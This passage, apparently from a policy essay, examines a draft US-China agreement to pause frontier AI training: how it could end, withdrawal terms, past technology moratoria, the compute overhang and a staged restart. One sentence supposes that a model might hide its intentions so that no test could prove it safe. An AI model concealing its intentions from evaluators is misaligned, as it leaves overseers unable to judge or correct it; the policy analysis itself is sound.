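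| Political decision | An amendment to the draft agreement | The American and Chinese governments | The pause continues |

A fixed end date is easy to understand and gives everyone a reason to hurry with safety research, but the research may not be finished in time. Companies and states can also prepare for the date, and the last months of the pause may be the least stable.

A scientific condition for ending the pause fits the purpose better, but someone has to judge whether it has been met. Scher and colleagues suggest several requirements, including years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project that would proceed with caution. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these comes with a test for deciding when it has been satisfied. In a 2023 survey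 that the drafters cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Nobody has said how far that share would have to fall before research could restart. Many of the experts would also have a personal interest in the decision, since a restart would let AI researchers return to their old work. And if a model might hide its intentions, there may be no examination that could prove it safe.

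The draft agreement has no end date and no article listing conditions for ending it. The parties would review it every three years, and any amendment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Either of the two could therefore keep the pause in force, even if every other country wanted to lift it.

A country could also leave after giving 12 months' notice. It would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it would still face Protective Actions afterwards. These terms are so harsh that a state determined to build superintelligence might prefer to cheat. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A stronger option, which they left out of the draft, would be switches that let the United States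 and China permanently disable each other's chips.

Opponents of a long pause have observed that technology moratoria tend to either end quickly or become indefinite bans. The recombinant-DNA pause and the 2014 funding pause ended within a few years. The bans on human cloning and on editing inherited genes remain in force in many countries. Germany began a three-month shutdown of some of its nuclear reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and the pause became part of a complete withdrawal from nuclear power. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 fits neither group well. It is counted among the lasting bans because a treaty followed in 1963, but the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961, and the treaty still allowed underground tests.

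These cases are few and very different, so they are weak evidence of how likely each outcome would be for AI. They do suggest that a drafter should not rely on the word "temporary". The bans that lasted were mostly on things few people needed. General-purpose AI is already useful to many companies, which would press to end the pause, while people who feared for their jobs might want to keep it.

### What happens on the day after

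The most common technical objection to a pause is that it would store up progress and release it all at once. Chips would get better and more plentiful while nobody could use them for large training runs, and researchers would collect ideas they could not test at full scale. When the pause ended, developers could combine the chips and ideas in one enormous run. Critics call this unused potential an overhang.

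How much more effective training a dollar would buy after a pause depends heavily on what the pause covers. The critics assume that a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two and a half years, which means four times as much after a five-year pause. If algorithms also kept improving by a factor of 3 each year, they would add a factor of 243, and a dollar would buy almost 1,000 times as much effective training. If research fell to a tenth of its former level and progress slowed in proportion, algorithms would add a factor of only 1.7, and a dollar would buy about 7 times as much. If chips stopped improving as well, it would buy only 1.7 times as much. These figures leave out the growing number of chips, which a pause could limit separately, as the hardwired pause would.

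Developers would have made at least this much progress without a pause, and probably more, but critics worry that a pause would eliminate the intermediate models. Without one, a thousandfold increase would take years and produce a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, so researchers could find and correct the faults of one before building the next. After a pause, developers might jump straight from the old models to something far more capable. Existing models would also have become more capable during the pause, because cheaper chips would let them run for longer.

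One answer is to lift the pause in stages. The agency could raise the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP by a factor of 3 at a time, with tests after each increase. That would take seven steps, or three and a half years at six months each. The critics reply that even a gradual restart would let capability rise faster than it would have without a pause, and that politicians would be unlikely to follow such a careful schedule. Every developer would be tempted to skip a step and would suspect the others of doing so. The chip registers and inspections would therefore have to stay in place for years after training resumed.

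Another possibility is to dismantle the chips and factories. Scher and colleagues write that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would almost remove the risk of a sudden jump. They decided against dismantling because people would also lose the AI systems they already use.
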